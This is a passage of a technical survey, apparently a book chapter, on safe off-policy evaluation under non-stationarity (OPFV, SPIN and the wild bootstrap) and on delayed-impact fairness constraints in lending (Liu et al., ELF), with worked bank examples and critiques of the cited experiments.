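If the bank wants to know how a policy will do next December, last December may be a better guide than the trend since summer. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, built an estimator on this idea, called OPFV (Off-Policy Estimator for the Future Value). It handles single decisions, not sequences. Let $c(t)$ be the category of date $t$, such as its month or weekday, and $t'$ the target date. With $\pi_b$ for the old policy, $\pi_e$ for the new one and $\hat q$ for a model that predicts the reward from features,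 date and action, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\{\frac{\mathbf{1}[c(t_i)=c(t')]}{\Pr(c(t'))}\,\frac{\pi_e(a_i \mid x_i,t')}{\pi_b(a_i \mid x_i,t_i)}\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,t_i,a_i)\big)+\sum_a \pi_e(a \mid x_i,t')\,\hat q(x_i,t',a)\right\}.$$

The last term is the model's prediction for the target date, and the first term corrects it using the model's errors on matching dates. If the records are spread evenly over a year and the category is the month, records from last December get an extra weight of 12 and all others get 0.

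The estimator needs at least some records from the target's category. If the distribution of features $x$ doesn't change over time, its bias is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(q(x,t,a)-q(x,t',a)\big)-\big(\hat q(x,t,a)-\hat q(x,t',a)\big)\;\Big|\; c(t)=c(t')\Big],$$

where $q$ is the true expected reward and the new policy chooses the action. Suppose 40% of customers caught up last December and 45% will next December. Without a model, the estimate would be 5 points too low. A model that predicts the 5-point rise removes the bias, even if it places both Decembers 20 points too high, because only the *difference* between matching dates matters.

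A finer category, such as weekday and month together, reduces bias if the matching dates resemble the target more closely, but it leaves fewer records and so increases variance. Shimizu and colleagues choose the category that minimises an estimate of squared bias plus variance. They measure bias by comparing each category with the finest one, so the procedure can't detect a change that affects even that category.

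In the synthetic experiment, each method used one year's records to estimate performance in the next. OPFV's estimates followed the seasonal changes, while Prognosticator's were far off in some seasons. When the season had little influence on rewards, all the methods performed about equally. The test favoured OPFV because rewards changed over time only with the season and the weekday, so the second year repeated patterns from the first and had no long-term trend.

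The real-world test used a month of logs from the video app Kuaishou to learn recommendation policies for the following month. The reward was the fraction of a video that the user watched, which can exceed 1 when the user replays it:

| Method | Mean estimated value over 10 runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| OPFV, tuned category | 1.67 | 0.63 |
| OPFV, weekday | 1.60 | 0.56 |
| Reward model without time | 1.48 | 0.31 |
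| Prognosticator | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust policy gradient | 1.15 | 0.57 |
| Importance-weighted policy gradient | 1.02 | 0.70 |

OPFV had the highest averages, but the results varied too much for ten runs to show clearly that it outperforms the reward model that ignores time. The values are also off-policy estimates, not measurements from deploying the policies.

OPFV estimates a policy's future value but doesn't certify that the policy meets a constraint. It aims for a small average error, and it has no $\delta$ and no confidence bound to compare with a limit. Shimizu and colleagues point out that without data from the future, one can't build an estimator that converges to the true future value. A confidence interval for sampling error alone wouldn't account for the bias, which depends on how the target date differs from matching dates in the past. OPFV could still help choose a candidate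 model for a safety test.

### Abrupt breaks

Shimizu and colleagues classify Prognosticator as a method for abrupt change and mark it as unsuitable for smooth change, but Chandak and colleagues, who invented it, limit it to settings where every policy's performance changes smoothly. The disagreement probably comes from two meanings of "abrupt". Prognosticator treats the environment as constant within an episode and different in the next, which is abrupt in one sense, but the resulting changes in performance still have to follow a trend.

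An abrupt change can mislead the regression. Suppose a policy's success rate is 30% for three months, then rises to 60% when the bank improves its app and stays there. A straight line fitted to 30, 30, 30, 60 and 60 forecasts 69% for month 6, because it treats the single jump as part of a steady rise. If the required rate is 65%, the forecast is above it even though the policy's actual rate of 60% violates the constraint. Chandak and colleagues suggest adding methods that detect break points, but they did not test this.

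OPFV can handle sharp changes in performance that recur, such as those on weekends or public holidays, by using data from earlier weekends or holidays. Its formulation also permits any other change in rewards, but that doesn't mean the estimator can predict it. If a new law bans unsolicited calls in November, the correction in a forecast for December gives all its weight to records from the previous December, when the bank could still make such calls.

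## Testing a new policy against its forecast

App-first's forecast for month 6 was only 2 points above phone-first's, too small a lead to act on without a confidence interval. Chandak and colleagues' algorithm, SPIN (Safe Policy Improvement for Non-stationary settings), adds a safety test to this kind of forecast. It replaces a trusted policy only if, with high confidence, the new one will do at least as well in a future episode.

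### A benchmark that also moves

SPIN starts from a policy $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ that the user already trusts, such as a doctor's first prescription. The guarantee it aims for is

$$\Pr\big(J_{k+m}(a(D)) \ge J_{k+m}(\pi_{\text{safe}})\big) \ge 1-\delta ,$$

so the constraint function is $g(\pi) = J_{k+m}(\pi_{\text{safe}}) - J_{k+m}(\pi)$. The safe policy itself has $g = 0$ and is always acceptable. Where another Seldonian algorithm would return "no solution found", SPIN keeps using the safe policy.

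The guarantee is relative to the existing policy. If a patient's body changes so much that the doctor's existing prescription becomes harmful, a new policy can satisfy the constraint by being slightly less harmful. The guarantee also applies to the trend in performance, excluding random variation between episodes, so a policy that is better on trend can still do worse than the existing one in a particular episode.

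The safe policy's future performance is as unknown as the candidate's, so a test that compares the candidate's forecast with the safe policy's past average could approve a change for the worse. Suppose the bank trusted app-first and was considering a switch to phone-first. App-first averaged 45.4% over the five months, but it has been improving, and its forecast is 55.3%. Phone-first's forecast is 53.2%, which is about 8 points above app-first's past average but 2 points below app-first's forecast.

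SPIN therefore forecasts both policies. It computes a lower bound for the candidate and an upper bound for the safe policy, allows each a failure probability of $\delta/2$, and releases the candidate only if the lower bound is above the upper one. A worse candidate can pass only if at least one bound fails, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. (The printed pseudocode passes $\delta/2$ to a routine that halves it again. Run as printed, each bound has a nominal failure probability of $\delta/4$, and the test is stricter than the text requires.)

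A single bound on the difference between the policies would avoid the split. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests new policies this way in a setting without drift. The same should work for SPIN. Its forecast is a weighted sum of past estimates, so the user could subtract one policy's estimates from the other's and forecast the difference. Subtracting would also remove noise the policies share, such as a good month that raises both estimates.

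### One round of SPIN

1. Run the current policy for $m$ episodes and record the states, actions, action probabilities and rewards.
2. Divide these episodes between a training set and a test set, both of which grow from round to round.
3. Use the training set to find the candidate policy with the highest lower bound on its forecast.
4. Use the test set to compute the candidate's lower bound and the safe policy's upper bound.
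5. Run the candidate next if it passes, and the safe policy if it doesn't.

Since the chosen policy will run for $m$ episodes, SPIN forecasts its average performance over all of them. The search in the third step uses gradient ascent with a randomness bonus, as Prognosticator does. The search also uses a kind of confidence interval that takes less computation than the test's but is less accurate, which doesn't affect the guarantee.

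### Many histories out of one

The point forecast comes from importance weighting and regression on time features. To compute a bound, SPIN must also estimate how much the forecast would vary if the past had turned out differently, even though only one past was observed. Chandak and colleagues used the wild bootstrap, a technique from econometrics that creates artificial histories by randomly flipping the signs of the regression errors.

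Write $\hat J_i$ for the estimate in episode $i$, $\tilde J_i$ for the fitted trend, and $e_i = \hat J_i - \tilde J_i$ for the residual. With the forecast weights $\zeta_i$ from before, the standard error of the forecast is

$$\hat s = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \zeta_i^2 e_i^2} .$$

The bootstrap then runs as follows.

1. Draw a sign $v_i$ for each episode, $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability.
2. Form pseudo-estimates $\hat J_i^* = \tilde J_i + v_i e_i$.
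3. Refit the trend to the pseudo-estimates, which gives a new forecast $\hat J_{k+m}^*$ and, from the new residuals, a new standard error $\hat s^*$.
4. Record the studentised error $t^* = (\hat J_{k+m}^* - \hat J_{k+m})/\hat s^*$, which measures the forecast's movement in units of its own standard error.
5. Repeat, sort the values of $t^*$, and read off the quantiles.

The candidate's lower bound is $\hat J_{k+m} - t^*_{1-\delta/2}\,\hat s$, and the safe policy's upper bound is its own forecast minus $t^*_{\delta/2}\,\hat s$, where $t^*_{\delta/2}$ is normally negative.

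For app-first, one draw of signs gives this history:

| Month | Estimate | Fitted line | Residual | Sign | Pseudo-estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38.8 | −0.8 | + | 38.0 |
| 2 | 41 | 42.1 | −1.1 | + | 41.0 |
| 3 | 49 | 45.4 | 3.6 | + | 49.0 |
| 4 | 48 | 48.7 | −0.7 | − | 49.4 |
| 5 | 51 | 52.0 | −1.0 | − | 53.0 |

The new line forecasts 57.6% for month 6, 2.3 points above the original forecast. The new standard error is 0.91, so $t^* = 2.54$. Five months have only 32 possible sign patterns, and this one gives the largest value, so it can serve as the 97.5th percentile. The original standard error is 1.18, which puts the lower bound at $55.3 - 2.54\cdot 1.18 = 52.3$%. That is below even the central forecast for phone-first, 53.2%, so a bank that trusted phone-first would keep using it. The number of patterns doubles with each additional episode, so SPIN samples 500 of them for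 each bound in the safety test.

### Why the simpler intervals don't fit

An ordinary $t$ interval assumes that the errors are normal and equally variable in every episode. Importance weighting violates both assumptions. When the bank chose by tossing a coin, a phone call had a weight of 1.6 in the estimate for phone-first. If the bank had phoned only 5% of customers in some month, each call that month would have had a weight of 16, and that month's estimate would have been far noisier than those for neighbouring months. Multiplying such weights over many steps also produces heavy tails, where a rare record dominates the estimate.

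The wild bootstrap leaves every residual at its own date and changes only its sign, which preserves the differences in noise between episodes. The better-known bootstraps have problems here. The pairs bootstrap resamples episodes together with their dates, which treats a fixed sequence of dates as random draws. The residual bootstrap keeps the dates but shuffles the residuals among them, so the noise from a 16-fold weight could be assigned to a month with little noise. Resampling whole blocks of consecutive episodes requires a stationary process, which is the assumption SPIN is meant to drop.

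Randomly flipping signs makes the artificial errors symmetric, but importance-weighted estimates are often skewed. Flipping signs also can't reproduce a large weight that hasn't occurred yet.

### Coverage in the limit

Chandak and colleagues prove that the interval has the right coverage as the number of episodes grows:

$$\Pr\Big(\hat J_{k+m} - t^*_{1-\delta/2}\,\hat s \;\le\; J_{k+m} \;\le\; \hat J_{k+m} - t^*_{\delta/2}\,\hat s\Big) \longrightarrow 1-\delta \qquad \text{as } k \to \infty .$$

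The proof takes a theorem by Djogbenou, MacKinnon and Nielsen about regression coefficients and applies it to a forecast, which is a linear combination of such coefficients. The proof requires the assumed trend to be correct, every action to have had some minimum probability in the past, the episodes to be independent, and the time features to be a Fourier basis.

The theorem gives no bound on the failure rate at any finite $k$. SPIN is therefore quasi-Seldonian by the framework's standard, like an algorithm that relies on a $t$-test. With the bank's five months of data, an ordinary $t$ interval would put app-first's lower bound at 47.5%, nearly 5 points below the bootstrap's. If the monthly errors were normal and equally variable, the ordinary interval would have exactly the stated coverage, so the bootstrap's smaller margin is probably too small.

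The Fourier condition also narrows the theorem more than it may seem to. A fixed set of waves repeats, so letting $k$ grow means watching the same cycle again and again. The bank's straight line is outside the theorem, since its time feature grows without bound. (The printed features are sines and cosines of whole multiples of $2\pi$ times the episode number, and these are constant at whole numbers. A user has to rescale time first, and choose the period.)

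### Testing twice on the same episodes

Each safety test should use episodes that no earlier test has used. SPIN instead reuses episodes from earlier tests, because confidence intervals based only on the latest few episodes would be very wide and almost no policy would pass.

Reusing test data makes later candidates depend on the data used to test them, even though the training and test sets never share an episode. The result of one test determines which policy runs next, and therefore what the new training episodes contain. The next candidate depends on those episodes and is tested on the old test data again. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge the resulting error and argue from their experiments that it can be negligible compared with the error from assuming stationarity. They didn't run a version with fresh test data each time, so we don't know how much of SPIN's observed failure rate comes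 from the reuse.

As with daily retraining, $\delta$ applies to each test separately, so the chance of releasing at least one worse policy can grow with the number of tests.

### The recommender and the simulated patient

The first experiment simulated a recommender system whose user had seasonal tastes. The safe policy recommended each item with a probability proportional to its initial reward. The second experiment used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. Each episode lasted one day, and the policy set two numbers in the usual formula for a mealtime insulin dose. The patient's body parameters oscillated between two configurations, and the safe policy was close to optimal for the first day.

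In both experiments, $\delta$ was 0.05 and a "speed" setting controlled how fast the environment changed, with 0 meaning no change. The comparison algorithm was a stationary safety test in the style of Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, which compares policies by their average performance over past episodes. At each speed, Chandak and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 random settings per algorithm instead of picking the best. Some settings gave SPIN too few waves to fit the true trend.

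For the recommender, they also varied parts of the algorithm. The percentages after each name are the shares of data for training and testing, and improvement is the normalised gain over the safe policy:

| Method | Improvement at speeds 0, 1, 2, 3 | Violations (%) at speeds 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN, 50–50 | 0.62, 0.28, 0.21, 0.18 | 0, 4.7, 6.4, 6.6 |
| SPIN, 75–25 | 0.56, 0.22, 0.17, 0.14 | 0, 3.6, 5.1, 5.4 |
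| SPIN, 25–75 | 0.48, 0.29, 0.21, 0.19 | 0, 4.6, 6.5, 7.0 |
| SPIN, search by highest forecast, 50–50 | 0.70, 0.28, 0.24, 0.19 | 0.2, 4.9, 6.3, 7.1 |
| Forecast without a safety test | 0.73, 0.22, 0.16, 0.19 | 9.4, 37.6, 40.2, 38.6 |
| Stationary safety test, 50–50 | 0.85, 0.12, 0.07, 0.07 | 0, 19.8, 15.3, 11.9 |

The safety test is mostly what keeps SPIN's violation rate down, and how SPIN searches for a candidate policy hardly affects it. A forecasting algorithm without the test ran a policy worse than the safe one in nearly 40% of cases when the environment changed. It also gained no more than SPIN overall, because the losses from its bad policies cancelled the gains from its good ones.

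With the even split, though, SPIN's violation rate exceeds its 5% target at speeds 2 and 3. Each figure comes from roughly 10,000 runs, so this is unlikely to be chance. If the experiments used the pseudocode as printed, the nominal limit was actually 2.5%, and SPIN missed it by more. The figures are also averages over settings, so an average of 6.6% could include some settings well below 5% and others far above it.

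In a stationary environment, SPIN gained less than the stationary test (0.62 versus 0.85) because it allows for a trend that doesn't exist there. At the other speeds of change, SPIN gained more than twice as much as the stationary test.

In the diabetes simulation, the performance trend violated SPIN's assumption because the effect of the oscillating parameters on performance has no known form. SPIN still kept its violation rate near 5%, while the stationary test had a severe failure rate whenever the patient's body changed. Both methods improved on the prescription by similar amounts. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the recommender because it relies on averages. A policy's true performance could not be calculated in the simulator, so for each episode Chandak and colleagues compared the average return of all released candidates with that of the safe policy. An episode with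 many good candidates and a few dangerous ones could therefore count as entirely safe.

### Slow drift fools a stationary test more often

The stationary test's violation rate falls from 19.8% to 11.9% as the recommender's environment changes faster. This is surprising, because one would expect the false assumption of stationarity to do the least harm when the environment changes slowly.

Chandak and colleagues attribute the result to the width of the intervals. Past performance fluctuates more when change is fast than when it is slow, which makes the intervals wider. With wide intervals, no new policy passes the test, and the safe policy stays in use.

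Suppose a candidate's lead over the safe policy shrinks steadily over 24 months, from +10 points to −2, with monthly noise of 5 points. Its average lead is 4 points, and a stationary 95% $t$-test gives a lower bound of about +1.8, so the candidate passes even though it will be 2.5 points worse than the safe policy next month. If the lead instead fell six times as fast, from +40 to −32, the average would still be 4 points, but the monthly figures would vary so much that the lower bound would drop to about −3.9 and the candidate would fail.

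The second candidate would have been much worse than the other, at 35 points behind, but the violation rates don't measure that difference. The pattern must also reverse near zero, since the stationary test had no violations at speed 0. Drift is dangerous when it is large enough to change which policy is better but small enough to be mistaken for noise.

### Finite samples and sudden breaks

As of late 2026, no published method appears to give SPIN's guarantee for a finite number of episodes, or to maintain it when performance changes abruptly. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) still cites SPIN as the extension of the Seldonian framework to nonstationary decision processes.

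A crude finite-sample bound is easy to write down if one accepts the assumed trend. The forecast is a weighted sum of independent estimates, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

$$b\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/\delta)\textstyle\sum_i \zeta_i^2} ,$$

where $b$ is the range of one estimate. For a straight line extended by one episode, $\sum_i \zeta_i^2$ is about $4/k$. The estimates for phone-first can range from 0 to 160%, and a margin of 5 points with a failure probability of 0.025 would take about 7,500 episodes. At one a month, that is over 600 years.

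*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) extends the wild bootstrap from a policy's average return to the whole distribution of its future returns, so a user could limit the chance of a very low return. The extension still assumes that change is smooth. In the paper's simulations, bounds that ignored drift failed to contain the true future distribution. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* replaces the Fourier basis with a regression of each episode's performance on that of earlier episodes. The regression was less sensitive to its settings, but it produces point forecasts without confidence bounds.

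Breaks are easier to handle if the user can wait for data collected after the break. *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (2023) lets the environment change between periods, such as weeks, and combines plentiful old data with a small sample from the current period to give an interval for current performance. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) gives bounds that stay valid however often the user checks them, including for policy values that change over time. These bounds cover decisions already made, and extending them to future decisions would again require assuming a trend.

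*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) bounds the total constraint violation over a long run of learning, without testing each policy before release. Individual policies may still violate the constraint, and the user must know in advance how much the environment will vary in total.

Most finite-sample methods for improving on a safe policy assume a stationary environment. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) selects and tests policies on the same data by making the selection insensitive to any single record. SPIN would need something close to this because it reuses test data, but the proof in *SNPL* requires independent records from one distribution. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how far a new policy may depart from a safe one, with a finite-sample guarantee on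 average risk. It assumes that only the policy changes, not the environment.

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) comes closest to addressing sudden change, using forecasts of the environment's condition. Tomashevskiy trained simulated cars in traffic whose density and aggressiveness could switch between episodes. The system infers the current condition, predicts which conditions could come next, with a margin for error, and blocks manoeuvres that look unsafe under any of them. When conditions had a 30% chance of switching after each episode, cars collided in 17.5% of cases without protection, 6.7% with a fixed safety rule and 0.2% with the full system.

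Those are large reductions, but the guarantee holds only if the predictions are calibrated, which requires the switches to follow a learnable pattern. The method sets its margin from forecast errors one episode ahead but applies it to forecasts ten or more episodes ahead. The results on other road layouts also need checking, because the averages for the separate highway test are identical to those for the main merging task. A companion paper, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026), likewise describes its safety properties as conditional on accurate predictions, a limit on how much the environment changes, and at least one safe action at every moment.

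## Constraints on the delayed effects of decisions

A loan harms a borrower who can't repay it, because a default lowers the borrower's credit score and makes the next loan harder to get. A constraint on approval rates ignores this harm because it counts every approval as a benefit. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean et al., 2018) showed that equal approval rates can therefore leave a disadvantaged group worse off than if the bank had maximised its profit without this constraint. An alternative is to constrain the delayed impact itself, such as the change in credit scores or savings after the decision.

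### How equal approval rates can lower credit scores

In the model of Liu and colleagues, an applicant with credit score $x$ repays with probability $\rho(x)$. Repaying raises the score by $c_+$ and defaulting lowers it by $c_-$, so the expected change for an approved applicant is

$$\Delta(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) - c_-\,\big(1-\rho(x)\big) .$$

A refusal leaves a borrower's score unchanged. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, repaying a loan raises the score by $c_+ = 75$ and defaulting lowers it by $c_- = 150$, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs a chance above 80% to expect a profit, so it is more cautious than the borrowers' interests require. Liu and colleagues prove that such a bank can't lower a group's average score by maximising profit.

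Suppose the bank approves a group's applicants from the highest score down. The *outcome curve* plots the group's average score change against the share approved. It rises while the next applicant has a positive $\Delta$, then falls, and can drop below zero.

As an invented example, let group A be 18% of applicants and group B 82%. Profit is in units of the profit on one repaid loan:

| Chance of repaying | Share of group A | Share of group B | Expected score change | Expected profit |
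|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 70% | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 70% | 20% | 20% | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 40% | 60% | 10% | −60 | −2 |

Group A's average change is +10.5 points if the bank approves 20% of the group. It peaks at +12 with 40% approved, returns to zero at 60%, and is negative beyond that. Four lending rules lead to different points on this curve:

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Average change in A | Average change in B | Profit per 100 applicants |
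|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 20% | 70% | +10.5 | +36.8 | 30.5 |
| Demographic parity | 70% | 70% | −6 | +36.8 | 17.9 |
| Equal opportunity | 40% | 51% | +12 | +27.0 | 21.1 |
| Best scores in A | 40% | 70% | +12 | +36.8 | 28.7 |

Under demographic parity, the bank must use one approval rate for both groups. Group B is so much larger that the bank would rather make bad loans in group A than give up good ones in group B. If group A were more than 20% of applicants, losses on its loans would matter more to the bank's profit, and the most profitable common rate would drop to 40%. Group A's average change would then be +12 instead of −6. A demographic shift can therefore reverse the effect of a parity rule if the bank re-optimises its approval rate afterwards.

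Equal opportunity, which here means approving the same fraction of the people who would repay in each group, works better for group A in this example. But Liu and colleagues found settings where it lowers a group's average score and demographic parity raises it. If the disadvantaged group is very unequal internally, equal opportunity can also make the bank approve fewer people in that group than it would to maximize profit alone.

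Liu and colleagues also ran the model on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black applicants, while equal opportunity and profit maximisation did not. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the three rules lowered it. The scores and repayment rates were real, but they chose the score changes of +75 and −150 themselves.

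The last rule in the table is the paper's alternative to a fairness criterion. Under this rule, the bank maximises group A's average score subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, the rule achieves the best result for group A and loses much less profit than either fairness criterion. But the bank must know $\Delta(x)$, and few lenders could specify how a loan will change someone's finances.

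### Learning from recorded impacts

Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, replace the formula for $\Delta$ with records of what happened to people after earlier decisions. Their algorithm, ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), is Seldonian. Each record contains a person's features, label and fairness attribute, the old model's decision $\hat y$, and the impact $I$ that followed (higher is better), such as the person's savings rate two years later.

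The constraint function is

$$g(\theta) = \tau - \mathbb{E}[I_\theta \mid \xi] ,$$

where $I_\theta$ is the impact when model $\theta$ makes the decisions, $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable average, and $\xi$ is an event such as living in the countryside. A user can protect several groups by adding a constraint for each. ELF can also limit the gap in average impact between two groups, or combine a delayed-impact constraint with an ordinary fairness constraint.

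The records show impacts under the old model $\beta$ only. ELF therefore uses off-policy evaluation with a single step. If $\pi_\theta(x,\hat y)$ is the probability that the new model makes decision $\hat y$ for a person with features $x$, the estimate from one record is

$$\hat I = \frac{\pi_\theta(x,\hat y)}{\beta(x,\hat y)}\,I .$$

Suppose the old model approved rural applicants with probability 0.5. Two years later, those it approved were saving 6% of their income on average and those it refused were saving 4%, for an overall average of 5%. A new model would approve 70%. Approved records get a weight of $0.7/0.5 = 1.4$ and refused records get $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$, so the estimated average is

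$$0.5\cdot 1.4\cdot 6 + 0.5\cdot 0.6\cdot 4 = 5.4\% .$$

With $\tau = 5\%$, the new model has $g = -0.4$ and is acceptable.

As usual, the safety test then computes $\tau - \hat I$ for each relevant person and bounds the mean with a $t$-test or Hoeffding's inequality. ELF doubles the width of the confidence interval while searching for a candidate model, because a model chosen from many on the same data tends to look better than it is.

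If applicants' savings rates after each decision have a standard deviation of 10 points, the example model needs about 2,100 rural safety records to pass a $t$-test with $\delta = 0.05$, assuming the sample matches the population.

Weber and colleagues also prove that ELF is consistent, meaning that if some model satisfies the constraint by a margin, the probability that ELF returns an acceptable model approaches one as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that similar models have similar costs and that sample accuracy converges to true accuracy. It gives no rate of convergence, so a user can't use it to work out how many records to collect. The theorem also doesn't apply if $\tau$ is the old model's average impact and no model can improve on it, because the best available $g$ is then exactly zero.

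The theorem limits the failure probability for each constraint separately. If every constraint has the same $\delta$, the joint guarantee is equally strong, because a candidate that violates any constraint must pass that constraint's test to be accepted, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

### A threshold estimated from past data

When the goal is to do no worse than the old model, Weber and colleagues suggest setting $\tau$ to the average impact in the records. That average is an estimate, but the proof treats $\tau$ as a fixed number, so the guarantee doesn't cover the error in the estimate.

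If the bank estimates $\tau$ from a separate set of records as large as the safety data, the test can be too lenient, because the comparison contains two sampling errors and the test allows for only one. When a new model makes almost the same decisions as the old one but is very slightly worse, the two errors are equally large, and with $\delta = 0.05$ the model would pass in about 12% of repetitions.

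ELF's experiments computed $\tau$ from the same data set that supplied the safety data. The errors in $\tau$ and in the estimate for the new model then partly cancel, because a sample of unusually good savers raises both. This usually makes the test stricter than necessary. The test can still be too lenient if impacts under the new model would have less than half the variance they had under the old one.

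A simple remedy is to test the difference between the models directly, using

$$\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(x,\hat y)}{\beta(x,\hat y)} - 1\right) I$$

for each record. The mean of this quantity is the new model's average impact minus the old model's, so no separate threshold is necessary. In the savings example, it also reduces the number of rural records from about 2,100 to about 340.

### What has to be true of the records

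**The method assumes that past decisions were partly random, with known probabilities.** If the old model approved everyone with a score above 650 and refused everyone else, the records can't show how high scorers would have fared if refused, or low scorers if approved. Weber and colleagues consider this assumption easy to satisfy, since many classifiers give every label a positive probability. But most lenders apply a cutoff to that probability, so their decisions aren't random. To meet the assumption, the bank would have to draw each decision at random using the model's probabilities and record those probabilities. Very small probabilities are allowed, but they lead to large weights.

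The old decisions must also depend only on the recorded features, as in the correction for selective labels.

The impact depends on the decision, not on which model made it. A loan should affect a borrower's savings in the same way whether a neural network or a simpler model approved it. This assumption could fail if the old model's approvals included a meeting with an adviser and the new model's don't.

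ELF assumes that a decision about one person doesn't affect the outcome for anyone else. A loan that lets one bakery in a town expand may raise its owner's savings, but if all five bakeries get loans, the main result may be cheaper bread. Records of past loans would then overstate the benefit of a model that approves many more people.

The assumption that the world hasn't changed since the bank collected the data is the hardest to defend, because measuring a delayed impact takes time. If the bank records decisions during year 1 and savings two years later, it has the complete data at the end of year 3. A model that it deploys in year 4 will affect savings in year 6. The test therefore uses outcomes from three years before the ones it is supposed to guarantee. Adding records from earlier years would narrow the confidence interval but make the data older.

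Suppose rents rise in the meantime, so that rural borrowers save only 3% of their income while refused applicants still save 4%. The new model, which approves 70% of applicants, now leads to average savings of 3.3%. This is below both the 5% threshold and the 3.5% that the old model would now achieve. The new model passed because loans used to help people save, but loans now reduce savings, so approving more applicants lowers the average.

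Weber and colleagues concede that enough changes can accumulate while the outcomes come in to make the assumption unreasonable, and they leave guarantees for a changing world to future work. Forecasting methods like SPIN's might relax the assumption, but each point in the time series would take two years to arrive. If the change in group shares is known, the bank could multiply ELF's weight by Shifty's group weight, as long as the distribution of features and of each decision's impact stays the same within each group.

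ELF also needs more data than a lender normally keeps. Someone has to track the savings of refused applicants, who have no further dealings with the bank. The records are supposed to include a repayment label for every applicant, but the bank has none for those it refused.

### The foster-care experiment

Weber and colleagues tested ELF on US records of young people leaving foster care. The task was to predict from five features whether a person would have a full-time job afterwards, a prediction that might influence who gets financial support. The features were real, but the researchers resampled the job labels to make them depend on both race and the features. The delayed impacts were entirely synthetic:

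$$I = \alpha\,\hat y + (1-\alpha)\,Z .$$

Here $\hat y$ is 1 if the model predicts a job and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ is random noise with a mean of 2 for White people and 1 for Black people. The setting $\alpha$ controls how much the prediction matters. The new model's average impact had to be at least as high as the old model's for each race, with $\delta = 0.1$ per group.

In the main experiment, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and 500 trials for each amount of data, ELF never returned a model that violated either constraint. The baselines were ordinary logistic regression, Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and quasi-Seldonian algorithms, and all but logistic regression enforced static definitions of fairness such as demographic parity. All the baselines always violated the constraint for Black people and often or always violated the one for White people.

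With fewer than 1,000 records, ELF returned no model, but with 4,096 it returned one in 91% of trials. At 1,000 records its accuracy was 83%, compared with over 90% for the baselines, and the difference shrank as the data grew. An additional constraint required an accuracy of at least 75%. As $\alpha$, which sets how much predictions influence impact, approached zero, ELF needed more data to return a model and its accuracy fell from 90% to 84%. It still never returned a model that violated the constraints.

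The formula for $I$ makes the comparison with the baselines less impressive. A positive prediction adds the same amount $\alpha$ to everyone's impact, so the average impact in a group is

$$\alpha\,\Pr(\hat y = 1 \mid S=s) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[Z \mid S=s] .$$

Only the first term depends on the model, so apart from sampling error in the threshold, the constraint only requires the new model to make positive predictions at least as often as the old one in each group. A user could check that without any records of delayed impact. None of the baselines was designed to meet this requirement, so their failure isn't surprising.

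The experiment confirms that the weighting and the test work together. With zero failures in 500 trials, the true failure rate is at most 0.6% at 95% confidence. However, the experiment is weak evidence about cases like lending, where the same decision helps some people and harms others. The population also stayed the same throughout.

### When the same people come back

ELF considers one decision and one later measurement. But many applicants return to the bank, and an earlier loan affects their next application. Researchers who study long-term fairness usually model these repeated decisions as a Markov decision process whose state includes each person's qualifications.

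The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a method by Yin and colleagues (2023) for the case where nobody knows how decisions change the population. A modified upper-confidence-bound algorithm, which tries out actions whose value is still uncertain, learns to maximise total reward subject to a constraint on fairness summed over time. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) reports that Yin and colleagues prove probabilistic bounds on the total loss and the total fairness violation.

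A bound on the total violation doesn't protect people in any particular round. A total violation of 5 over 100 rounds could mean a violation of 0.05 in every round, or 0.5 in ten rounds and none in the others. The algorithm also learns by making decisions about real people, whereas ELF tests a model on old records before anyone uses it.

Lear and Zhang's method requires the average gain in qualifications over the whole process to be equal across groups. They split the difference in gains into a direct effect of the policy, an effect that passes through later states, and a part due only to the environment. Their training method penalizes the squared difference but doesn't include a confidence test. Equal gains don't rule out harm, because the difference is zero if both groups lose the same amount.

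#### Labels that only approval reveals

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) addresses the missing repayment labels of refused applicants. A lender cannot measure equal opportunity using approved applicants alone, because everyone in that sample who would repay has a loan, so the measured true-positive rate is 100% in every group.

Valdrighi and colleagues instead use a second model to predict the missing labels. Let $r_s$ be the refusal rate in group $s$, and let $\epsilon_s$ be the average amount by which the second model overestimates repayment among refused applicants. If the fairness measure is the difference in the share of people who would repay, then

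$$\text{measured difference} = \text{true difference} + (r_1\epsilon_1 - r_0\epsilon_0) .$$

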